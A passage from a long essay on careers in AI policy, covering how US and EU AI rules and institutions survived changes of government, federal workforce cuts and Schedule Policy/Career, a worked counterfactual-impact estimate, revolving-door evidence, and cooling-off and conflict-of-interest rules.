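Usefulness is consistent with the outcome in all twelve cases. Support across parties is consistent with ten. The exceptions are the limits on chip sales and the EU's high-risk rules, which had broad support but were still weakened. Legal form is the worst predictor. Some regulations survived and others didn't, the EU kept one part of a statute while postponing another, and both testing institutes survived without a statute.

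The test is biased towards usefulness, though, because it is easy to find a use for something after a government has kept it. Predictions would have been less accurate. In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 recent hires at NIST, and Axios reported that this might "gut" the testing centre, according to Lawfare. The centre signed up more companies a year later, which few people had expected at the time of the planned dismissals.

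Legal form affects how long a reversal takes. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order within hours of taking office. His administration took four months to announce that it wouldn't enforce the AI diffusion rule, and more than a year to replace a 2024 regulation protecting career civil servants. Statutes aren't always slower to change. EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules less than six months after the Commission proposed the delay.

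An order's contents can also survive its repeal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that Trump's budget office kept the chief AI officers, the changes to how agencies buy AI, and the public lists of how agencies use it. The lists began with an order Trump signed in 2020, and Congress wrote them into law two years later. Biden's staff had expanded lists that their successors already considered partly their own.

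Company policies changed without any election. The chief executive who made Anthropic's promise to hold models back was still in charge when the company dropped it. At OpenAI, the board committee's power to stop a release has outside legal backing and looks more durable than the safety teams did.

Elections were not the only reason people left their jobs. Kelly, Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan left around the end of Biden's term, as officials close to a president usually do. But Ball, Sacks, Burns and Fall left while the administration that had hired them was still in office, and Christiano and Hogarth kept their posts through a change of party.

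### The federal workforce since January 2025

By March 2026 the Trump administration had fired, laid off or bought out more than 387,000 federal employees and hired roughly 123,000, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is about one hire for every three departures.

Recent hires were the easiest to dismiss. New federal employees normally serve a probationary period of one or two years, during which they have few rights of appeal. In early 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, directed other agencies to fire most of them. Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck': Feds Defend Layoffs At 9th Circ* puts the number fired at 25,000. In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* held that the directive was unlawful and told agencies to correct the dismissed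 workers' records. The government appealed, and an appeals court heard the case on 28 August 2026 but had not ruled by early October, according to the federal employees' union AFGE.

Many of the AI specialists the Biden administration had recruited were still on probation. Its "AI Talent Surge", which began with the 2023 order, had hired about 250 people by October 2024, and officials planned to hire more than 500 others in the year to September 2025. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) reports that most of the experts were gone by April 2025, though this is an estimate from former officials, not an official count. The TIME article adds that others lost their jobs when Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) took over the US Digital Service and closed 18F, an office that built digital services for agencies.

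The hiring drive was fragile because it was so recent. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* found that about a quarter of the government's AI-specific job advertisements since 2016 had appeared in 2024 or later. Anyone hired through them was probably still on probation when the firings began, and so easier to dismiss than if they had joined two years earlier. Some agencies later reversed their cuts. The Food and Drug Administration fired nearly 50 people from its regulatory policy office and then ordered them back with a day's notice, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

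Trump also ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought people with new graduate degrees into agencies since 1977. A president had created it by executive order, and Trump ordered OPM to close it on 19 February 2025. A later president could restart it by executive order. The 2026 career review from 80,000 Hours still lists the programme as a way into the White House.

The smaller Presidential Innovation Fellows programme survived. It places experienced technologists in agencies. It began under Obama in 2012, and Congress put it into law in 2017. The General Services Administration, which runs it, announced a class of 17 in 2026 and presented it as serving Trump's priorities (GSA). This is modest evidence that a statute helps a programme last, though one this small and useful might have survived anyway.

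### Making senior career officials easier to fire

Schedule Policy/Career is a new job category for permanent officials who influence policy. Trump created the first version, Schedule F, in October 2020. Biden revoked it, and Trump revived it on his first day back in office. OPM (2026) issued the final rule, which took effect on 9 March. Trump ordered the first transfers on 3 June.

*Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counted more than 4,800 positions in the order, held by about 8,000 people. OPM's director said 97% of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main civil service pay scale. The White House budget office, with 518 staff, transferred 137 positions. The Commerce Department, which contains the testing centre and the export-control office, was among the five departments with the most transfers.

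These officials can no longer appeal a dismissal to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board, as McKenzie (2026) explains in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*. If they report wrongdoing, their own agency's general counsel reviews the complaint instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel, according to Defense One (2026).

The administration argues that voters cannot hold a president to account if officials who shape policy are almost impossible to remove. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* cites survey evidence that only a quarter of federal supervisors believe they could remove a serious underperformer. It says agencies will still fill these posts based on merit, not party. Critics doubt that this will happen in practice. Justice Connection (2026), in *OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees'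 Constitutional Rights*, argues that the rule exposes people to dismissal for their political beliefs, including many with no real discretion over policy.

The first transfers were far fewer than the 50,000 the administration first estimated. Bednar thinks the administration began with senior posts because they are the easiest to defend in court, and that it will probably add others if it wins. At least four organisations have sued. In *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*, both sides had finished arguing by mid-November over whether the judge should dismiss the case, but he had not blocked the policy, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Seven affected people asked to give evidence under pseudonyms, and the government opposed the request.

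A separate dispute could matter more. The administration claims that Article II of the Constitution lets the president fire career officials even if they have not been reclassified. A New York judge rejected this claim in October, saying it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). In June, the full federal appeals court that handles employment cases agreed to consider the same question (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). If the administration wins there and in the Supreme Court, career officials in any category may have little protection.

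Applicants have also faced a political test. From 2025, OPM asked people applying for most federal jobs to explain how they would advance the president's orders and priorities. According to AFGE, a judge blocked the question on 11 September 2026, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment, and OPM replaced it.

### The US Tech Force

The administration has also tried to recruit its own technologists. OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 with a target of 1,000 people. By late May 2026 it had hired about 200, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026), but only about ten had started work. The programme has no statute of its own, so a later administration could close it as easily as this one closed 18F.

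Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that the government doesn't necessarily expect recruits to stay, so the programme is a better route to a credential than to a permanent post. Its first corporate partners included OpenAI, xAI, Google and Nvidia, according to OPM, and partners can also lend staff for temporary government jobs. These staff bring skills that agencies lack, but some will expect to return to companies that sell to the government.

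### Who leaves after an election, and how the rest perform

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) followed the careers of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. Senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. The vacancies they left also seemed to encourage people just below them to stay and compete for promotion.

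*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees arrived and left as their party gained and lost power, but the civil service as a whole showed no such cycle. The two findings are compatible because a rise in departures among a few thousand senior people can be too small to detect in a workforce of about two million.

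Spenkuch and colleagues also compared the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and of the other party, which removes most differences between the kinds of people who join each party. When the president came from the other party, the contracts the officers oversaw had more delays, and cost overruns were about 8% larger. That effect is noticeable but far too small to suggest that officers refused to do their jobs. The researchers think the most likely cause is lower morale.

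Neither study covers the period since 2025. Both describe officials who could usually choose whether to stay, so the pattern may not hold for those an agency can now dismiss. Procurement is also easier to measure than policy advice, and an official who writes AI rules may have more chances to help or hinder a president than one who manages a contract.

### How a transition fills posts

A new president has about eleven weeks between election and inauguration to start filling roughly 4,000 posts. Preparation begins before the election, because the government gives the main candidates offices and support after the party conventions. Each candidate sets up a small team to collect names and draft orders. After the election, the winner's review teams visit agencies, read their briefings and report on what needs a quick decision. A personnel office then matches people to posts.

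Around 1,300 of the posts require Senate confirmation, which can take many months. Most White House staff don't need it and can start on the first day, which is why Chhabra was at the National Security Council in January 2021, long before many agencies had confirmed leaders. Junior appointees often arrive later because newly confirmed officials want a say in choosing them. Someone who misses the first round still has a chance the following spring or summer. Ball, for example, joined the White House in April 2025.

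A new administration gets names of job candidates from the campaign, former officials and friendly think tanks. Before the 2024 election, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, built a database of people who wanted to work for the next Republican president. Technical experts who have no contact with a campaign or one of these think tanks may never appear on a list, however good their research is.

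The November 2026 midterms changed who controls hiring in Congress but not in the executive branch. From January, the Democratic Senate can refuse to confirm Trump's nominees, including any new head of the export-control office, so he may rely more on acting officials. The director of the testing centre doesn't need confirmation, so the administration can fill that vacancy on its own. California will also get a new governor in January, who will inherit SB 53 and choose many of the officials who carry it out.

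The 2028 election will open more posts than the midterms did, even if a Republican wins, because Trump cannot serve a third term. When George H. W. Bush succeeded Ronald Reagan in 1989, he replaced many of Reagan's appointees even though both were Republicans. Campaigns will start hiring policy staff in 2027. People who want a White House job in January 2029 therefore have about a year to decide whom to help, and they may choose a candidate who loses the primary.

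### Waiting out of office

Since 1993, parties that lost the White House have regained it after either four or eight years. AI changes a lot in that time, so people who hope to return to government need work that keeps their knowledge current.

Think tanks suit people who want to prepare proposals and stay in touch with colleagues, as Chhabra and Matheny did at CSET. Companies offer more technical knowledge and better pay. Michael Kratsios was the US chief technology officer in Trump's first term. He spent the Biden years at Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, and returned to government in 2025 to run the White House science office.

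Working for a company can also make it harder to return to government, as Burns found at the testing centre. The risk depends on the next government's relations with that company, which an employee can't predict four years ahead. A think tank with contacts in both parties is probably safer, though less useful for learning how the newest models work.

People can keep making policy in state governments and Congress while they wait for the administration to change. New York's new AI office will need people who can judge safety frameworks and incident reports, skills also used at the federal testing centre. Committee aides in the minority have less power, but control of Congress can change every two years, so their wait may be shorter than a political appointee's.

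People who leave government often return to a higher post, and 80,000 Hours notes that this is common among former White House staff. They are usually hired back through former colleagues, because an incoming team has to fill thousands of posts quickly and starts with people it has worked with. The examples again exclude everyone who waited for an offer and never got one.

### Staying or resigning

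In February 2025, 21 employees of the US Digital Service resigned together after DOGE took it over. They wrote that they would not use their skills to put government systems and personal data at risk or to dismantle public services. They argued that staying would make them complicit, because the new leaders needed technical staff to carry out their plans. The resignations attracted attention but didn't stop the takeover.

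The usual argument for staying is that a replacement might do more harm. Miles Taylor, a homeland security official in Trump's first term, made a strong version of it in an anonymous *New York Times* article in 2018, writing that he and others inside the administration were working to frustrate parts of the president's agenda. A year later, after leaving, he wrote that he had been wrong to think unelected officials could steer the president for long.

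Taylor's article also gave Trump's supporters evidence for their complaint about the civil service. The June 2026 order calls the power to remove policy officials "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". An official who secretly obstructs a lawful policy overrides the voters, and people who approve of this under one president will probably object to it under the next. Career officials can instead argue against a policy before the decision, put their objections in writing and refuse an unlawful order.

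Appointees have less room for open disagreement because they represent the president. When Jim Mattis resigned as defence secretary in 2018, he told Trump that a president was entitled to a secretary whose views were closer to his own. Career staff have more reason to stay when they disagree, because a permanent civil service works only if people are willing to serve governments they voted against. If everyone who disagreed left after each election, the service would become partisan even if no jobs were reclassified.

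Career officials can still lose their jobs for objecting openly. The Justice Department fired Erez Reuveni, a career lawyer, in April 2025 after he admitted in court that the government had deported a man by mistake. He later became a whistleblower, and in October 2026 he gave a statement in one of the lawsuits against the new job category, Schedule Policy/Career. Officials in that category have even less protection if they do what he did.

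Staff at the American testing centre face a less dramatic version of this choice. Those who stayed after 2025 could keep testing models and help warn the public about Kimi K3, but they also had to accept new priorities and a reported pause in publication. An employee who thinks the tests are valuable has a good reason to accept both. That reason would disappear if officials told staff to falsify a result, or if nobody with power used the results. Agencies are hiring one person for every three who leave, so someone who resigns might not be replaced at all, rather than being replaced by someone worse, as the usual argument for staying assumes.

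## How much difference one person makes, and the risk of harm

An official's resignation changes more if the post stays empty than if a successor works in much the same way. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had someone else held the post. Most measures of officials' power ignore it. 80,000 Hours divides the federal government's discretionary budget among its roughly 4,000 political appointees, which gives about $425 million a year each. It treats this as an upper bound because several officials share control of the same money. But if one appointee did control $425 million, and someone else would have spent 99% of it the same way, the appointee would have changed the use of only $4.25 million.

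### A worked estimate

Someone choosing a career can estimate a post's counterfactual impact like this:

Expected impact = chance of reaching the post × chance that a policy window opens while one is there × difference from the likely replacement − expected harm

The numbers in this example are invented. A student hopes to influence a future rule on testing AI models, and a good rule is worth 100 points more than a bad one. She has a 10% chance of reaching a post with a say over the rule, and a 30% chance that an opportunity to shape it arises while she is there. Given that opportunity, the chance of a good rule would be 60% with her in the post and 50% with her likely replacement, so her presence would be worth 10 points. Her expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.3 points.

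If she gets the post, there is also a 5% chance that she makes a serious mistake her replacement would have avoided, which would do 20 points of harm. Her expected harm is 0.10 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.1 points. That leaves 0.2 points, equivalent to a 1 in 500 chance of turning a bad rule into a good one. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Low case | Net points | High case | Net points |
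|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the post | 10% | 2% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Chance of a window | 30% | 5% | −0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| Difference from replacement | 10 points | −10 points | −0.4 | 40 points | 1.1 |
| Chance of a serious mistake | 5% | 1% | 0.28 | 25% | −0.2 |

The difference between the student and whoever would otherwise hold the job matters most, partly because it can be negative. Her chance of reaching the post changes the size of the estimate but can't make it negative, since someone who never gets the job does neither good nor harm in it. With the other inputs unchanged, she breaks even if she raises the chance of a good rule by about 3.3 percentage points (1 ÷ 0.30).

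How much difference one person makes depends most on how far a concern for AI's long-term effects helps them make better decisions than a typical talented official. This is also the hardest input to estimate, and 80,000 Hours says it doesn't know the answer. There is at least some data on promotion. In a very simple model, 80,000 Hours calculates that a federal employee in Washington spends on average 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career officials.

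The estimate also leaves out what the student would have done otherwise. If she would have done useful research, she should subtract its value.

### Studies of individual officials

Economists have measured how much individual officials matter in jobs whose output is easy to count. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, studied 16 million public purchases in Russia. They used the contracts' text to group nearly identical goods, then looked at how prices changed when an organisation, such as a school or hospital, switched purchasing officers. They rated each officer on purchases for *other* organisations, so the rating didn't depend on the prices they were trying to explain.

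Prices fell by 18% on average when an organisation moved from an officer in the worst quarter to one in the best quarter. They rose by a similar amount after the opposite change, and there was no earlier trend in prices that would explain the result. Officers and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, about half each.

Best and colleagues also studied a rule that favoured Russian goods by paying winning bidders only 85% of their bid if they supplied foreign goods. The rule cut prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers applied it, but by only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. Ineffective buyers had been attracting few bidders, and the rule encouraged local firms to compete. This is good evidence that a rule's effects depend on who implements it. It also shows that a well-designed rule can partly make up for weak staff.

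*Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia, 2022) followed managers who moved between offices of Italy's social security agency. It measured productivity as the number of claims each office processed per worker, weighted by how long each type of claim should take. A manager one standard deviation above average, better than about 84% of managers, raised productivity by 10% without lowering quality. The managers could rarely hire or fire anyone, and the gain came mainly from older workers retiring when a more productive manager took over. Differences between managers explained 9% of the variation in productivity, while lasting differences between offices explained about three times as much.

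Results for larger organisations are mixed. Janke, Propper and Sadun found little evidence that the top directors of English public hospitals affected their hospitals' performance. In an article for VoxEU, they contrast these hospitals, which have 4,500 employees on average, with the schools and simpler public services where other researchers have found that managers matter. But *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, 2025) found that deaths in Chilean public hospitals fell by 8% after the government began recruiting hospital heads competitively and paying them more. The new heads had studied management, and many replaced doctors who hadn't.

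The Russian result applies best to AI jobs in which one person makes many similar decisions, such as reviewing licence applications for chip exports. It applies less well to writing a national plan that dozens of agencies can amend. Fenizia's result is more relevant to people who run teams, such as the head of the EU AI Office's safety unit. But a new team of young specialists has few older workers who could retire, so a good manager there would have to raise output some other way. Neither study measures whether a policy was wise, and greater efficiency can also mean that an official carries out a bad rule faster.

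### Whether the employer would have hired someone similar

These studies compare officials with one another, but the difference an applicant makes by taking a job depends on how much better she is than the runner-up. If applicants' ability follows a bell curve and the employer ranks them perfectly, the best of five applicants is on average 0.67 standard deviations ahead of the second best, and the best of 100 is only 0.36 ahead. If applicants varied as much as Fenizia's managers, hiring the best applicant instead of the runner-up would raise output by about 7% with five applicants and under 4% with 100. Real employers make mistakes in ranking people, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

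The objection that someone similar would have taken the job is strongest for popular posts with many qualified applicants and weaker where few people have the necessary knowledge, as with the equipment rules in the 2022 chip controls.

Low pay can also mean that the person who would probably take a government job otherwise is less capable. *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025) studied a limit that Italy placed on top public salaries in 2014. Managers affected by the cap became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, and the most productive were especially likely to go. It estimates that the cap lowered the productivity of public management by about 2% and saved only 0.1% of the cost of public employment. A capable person who accepts government pay may therefore make more difference where many of their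 peers have left.

An applicant and the runner-up can also have different goals. Two equally able lawyers might draft very different rules on releasing AI models, and no study of prices or insurance claims can measure the value of that difference. If the applicant's view is the mistaken one, hiring the applicant leads to a worse result than hiring the runner-up.

### Coming to share the employer's views

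People who take a job to change an institution may gradually adopt its views. They like their colleagues, hear the institution's arguments every day and depend on it for promotion. Company staff may also own shares that lose value if a release is delayed.

The cases provide little evidence of how often this happens. Several of OpenAI's safety staff resigned when they disagreed with the company, so those who remained would on average agree with it more, even if nobody had changed their mind. A change of view may also be correct. An engineer who joins a ministry may learn that a delay that seemed pointless gives small firms time to object to a rule. The best check is whether the evidence that changed her mind would also persuade an informed person outside the ministry.

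People who work outside government and AI companies face this problem too, because think tanks depend on donors and campaigners depend on supporters. But outsiders can usually criticise a company or minister without losing their jobs.

### Making weak safeguards look better

A respected safety researcher can make an employer look careful even when nobody follows her advice. 80,000 Hours warns that people in government may give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is, or that the risks are lower than they are. The same can happen at a company. Someone who trusted Anthropic's 2026 risk report because of who worked there would have missed the weaknesses that METR's reviewers found.

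Insiders can also correct false reassurance, as the officials who tested Kimi K3 did when they described the limits of their simulation. This argument for working inside depends on insiders being allowed to publish, so the reported pause on publication at the American testing centre weakened it. A safety specialist who can neither change a decision nor describe its weaknesses may help the employer's reputation more than safety.

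### How reversible mistakes are

80,000 Hours argues that a harmful government policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report or a company practice. The cases only partly support this, because governments dropped or postponed several major AI rules within months.

A policy's effects can last long after it is repealed. If the United States repealed its chip controls tomorrow, Chinese factories that have switched to domestic toolmakers might never switch back. The effects of failing to regulate can be just as permanent, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. 80,000 Hours also lists suppressing very beneficial technology among the harms that well-meaning officials might cause, and it warns that some kinds of government involvement could worsen a race between developers.

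Drafters can make mistakes easier to correct by including a review date or letting an agency update a number, as Biden's order did with its computing threshold. But an agency can also use this flexibility to weaken a good rule.

### Recruitment by one movement

The estimate for one student is misleading when many similar people take the same path. Suppose that 20 officials each have a 5% chance of misjudging a proposal. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is almost zero. If they all rely on the same argument from the same teachers, that chance could be close to 5%. Organised recruitment can therefore narrow a debate even when each recruit is competent and honest.

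This work can also provoke a backlash, as the dispute over Horizon's fellows in Congress did. 80,000 Hours warns that one person's bad behaviour in government may harm others from the same community, such as effective altruism, who want to work with officials. It also worries that tying AI safety to one ideological camp would make the subject easier to dismiss.

Defenders of such recruitment can point out that other interests recruit too. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found in *Generative Influence* that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now lobby on AI. Alongside so many lobbyists, a few dozen fellows with different priorities probably widen the debate in Congress. The defence is weaker for a small testing centre or White House team, where five people with the same background could be a majority. Recruiters could reduce the risk by choosing people who disagree with each other about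 AI, and fellows could reduce it by asking critics to review a draft before it reaches a decision maker.

### Whether outside pressure achieves more

Some of the clearest successes in these cases came from outside. Campaigns helped defeat two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, and David Sacks had already left the White House when he helped stop the May 2026 AI order.

Outsiders were most effective at stopping things. Writing a rule that works usually takes someone with access to the draft. A campaign may achieve more than another adviser if officials don't want to act, but it may produce only a badly drafted law if they want to act and don't know how.

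People can also switch between the two, as Miles Brundage did when he left OpenAI to promote independent audits. But moving between government and industry raises the question of what the new employer is paying for.

### What former officials sell

A former official can offer an employer expertise, access to old colleagues, or both. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by tracking former congressional staff who worked as lobbyists between 1998 and 2008. It measures how their revenue changed when the politician they had once worked for left Congress.

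Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue on average when that senator left, compared with similar lobbyists whose connections had not changed. For a typical lobbyist in the study, this was about $182,000 a year. Revenue fell within six months and was still about 20% lower after three years. The lobbyists knew as much about Congress after the senator left as before, so the loss shows how much clients had been paying for access.

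The size of the fall also depended on the senator's power. Revenue fell by 36% if the senator had served on the Finance Committee, but the researchers found no significant fall if the senator had served on neither of the two main money committees.

Lobbyists have contacts besides their old boss, so the result doesn't mean that access is worth 24% of a lobbyist's revenue and expertise the other 76%. It also doesn't prove that clients got the laws they wanted. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* found that lobbyists tended to follow politicians they knew to new subjects when those politicians changed committees, which suggests that they were selling access. But it also found that some experts got a hearing even from politicians of the other party, though connections earned a more consistent premium than expertise.

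People in AI policy can therefore lose part of their career capital in an election. They also have a reason to leave government while their contacts are still in power, which may be when their experience is most useful there.

AI companies have many former government officials to choose from. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The group campaigns to keep them out of top posts in a future Democratic administration. It searched only for officials who had joined AI firms, so its count can't show what share of officials did so or whether they changed any policy.

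### Rules on cooling off and conflicts of interest

Cooling-off periods limit the sale of access by temporarily barring former officials from lobbying their old colleagues. The Department of Commerce, which contains both the testing centre and the export-control office, sets out the main federal bans as they apply to its senior staff in *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026).

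| What a former senior official may not do for someone else | How long |
|---|---|
| Try to influence their old agency on any official matter | 1 year |
| Try to influence the government on a specific case that was under their responsibility in their last year | 2 years |
| Try to influence the government on a specific case they worked on substantially themselves | For as long as the case lasts |

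Breaking these rules can lead to up to five years in prison, but the rules leave large gaps. A former official may advise a company as soon as she leaves, as long as she doesn't contact the government herself or reveal protected information. The two longer bans cover only cases with identifiable parties, such as one company's licence application, so someone who wrote a general chip regulation could usually lobby on it after a year. For most senior staff, the export-control office and NIST, which houses the testing centre, count as separate agencies, so the one-year ban at one doesn't cover the other. For Senate-confirmed officials, the ban covers the whole department.

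Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving office, and former House members and senior congressional staff face one-year limits, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

Biden's ethics order added stricter rules for his appointees. According to The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025), these included a one-year ban on "shadow lobbying", in which a former official coaches the people who lobby. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A lawyer quoted in AP's *Trump has canceled Biden's ethics rules* (2025) said this also freed departing Biden officials from the restrictions as they looked for jobs.

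Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think cooling-off periods could work well because political connections lose their value quickly. But they suggest that the prospect of a well-paid job later may attract able people to badly paid staff posts. Very long bans might therefore leave government with weaker applicants, much as Italy's salary cap drove out good managers. A ban on shadow lobbying would limit access more directly, though it is hard to enforce because the advice is private.

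Other rules cover people coming into government. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers reminded 16 inspectors general that federal employees should not work on matters involving clients they represented in the past year. Officials with a financial interest in their work can get a waiver. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Sacks sold some holdings, including shares in Amazon and Meta, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a professor who specialises in government ethics, called his documents "sham ethics waivers". In an earlier letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators complained that outsiders couldn't check the claims in his cryptocurrency waiver because his financial disclosure wasn't public. Ian Hogarth handled his conflict of interest better by selling his AI holdings before he chaired the British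 taskforce.

In October 2025, Britain closed the watchdog that had advised on Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic. According to the Institute for Government, the prime minister's ethics adviser now handles cases involving former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles those involving former officials. Thomas-Symonds (2025) announced that the government also expects ministers who seriously breach the rules to repay their severance.

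### Tests to apply in post

Rules like these mainly cover money and lobbying, so people have to check for themselves whether they are still doing good. It helps if they list what they would refuse to do before they start the job, while they have no colleagues to disappoint. A model tester's list might include changing a result or signing a conclusion she doesn't believe. She can then compare her work with the original list every year. Anthropic revised its safety policy so often in 2026 that someone who compared each version only with the previous one could easily have missed how much it had changed overall.

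She should also write down what evidence would make her leave, and when she will check for it. In July 2023, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team could have decided to leave if the team hadn't received a certain amount of its promised computing power by the following January. Having no visible influence after a year is weaker evidence, because even a useful official may wait a long time for a chance to change policy. If a chance comes and nobody asks for her advice or reads it, she has a much better reason to leave. Savings make her more likely to follow through, since people who can't afford to resign tend to find reasons to stay.

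A person working in AI policy can check whether she makes a difference by writing down, before each important decision, what she thinks would happen without her. Months later, she can ask a colleague who was present whether her prediction was right. Most people overrate their own part in a success, but a written prediction makes this harder to do.

Finally, she needs someone outside who can check her judgement, preferably with a different employer, different funders and different views on AI. Secrecy limits what they can discuss, so 80,000 Hours advises people to keep track of where each piece of confidential information came from and who may hear it. A government ethics official can help with legal questions, but works for the government. The Department of Commerce warns its staff that attorney-client privilege doesn't protect what they tell its ethics officials, so an employee thinking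 of reporting her own agency should talk to her own lawyer first.
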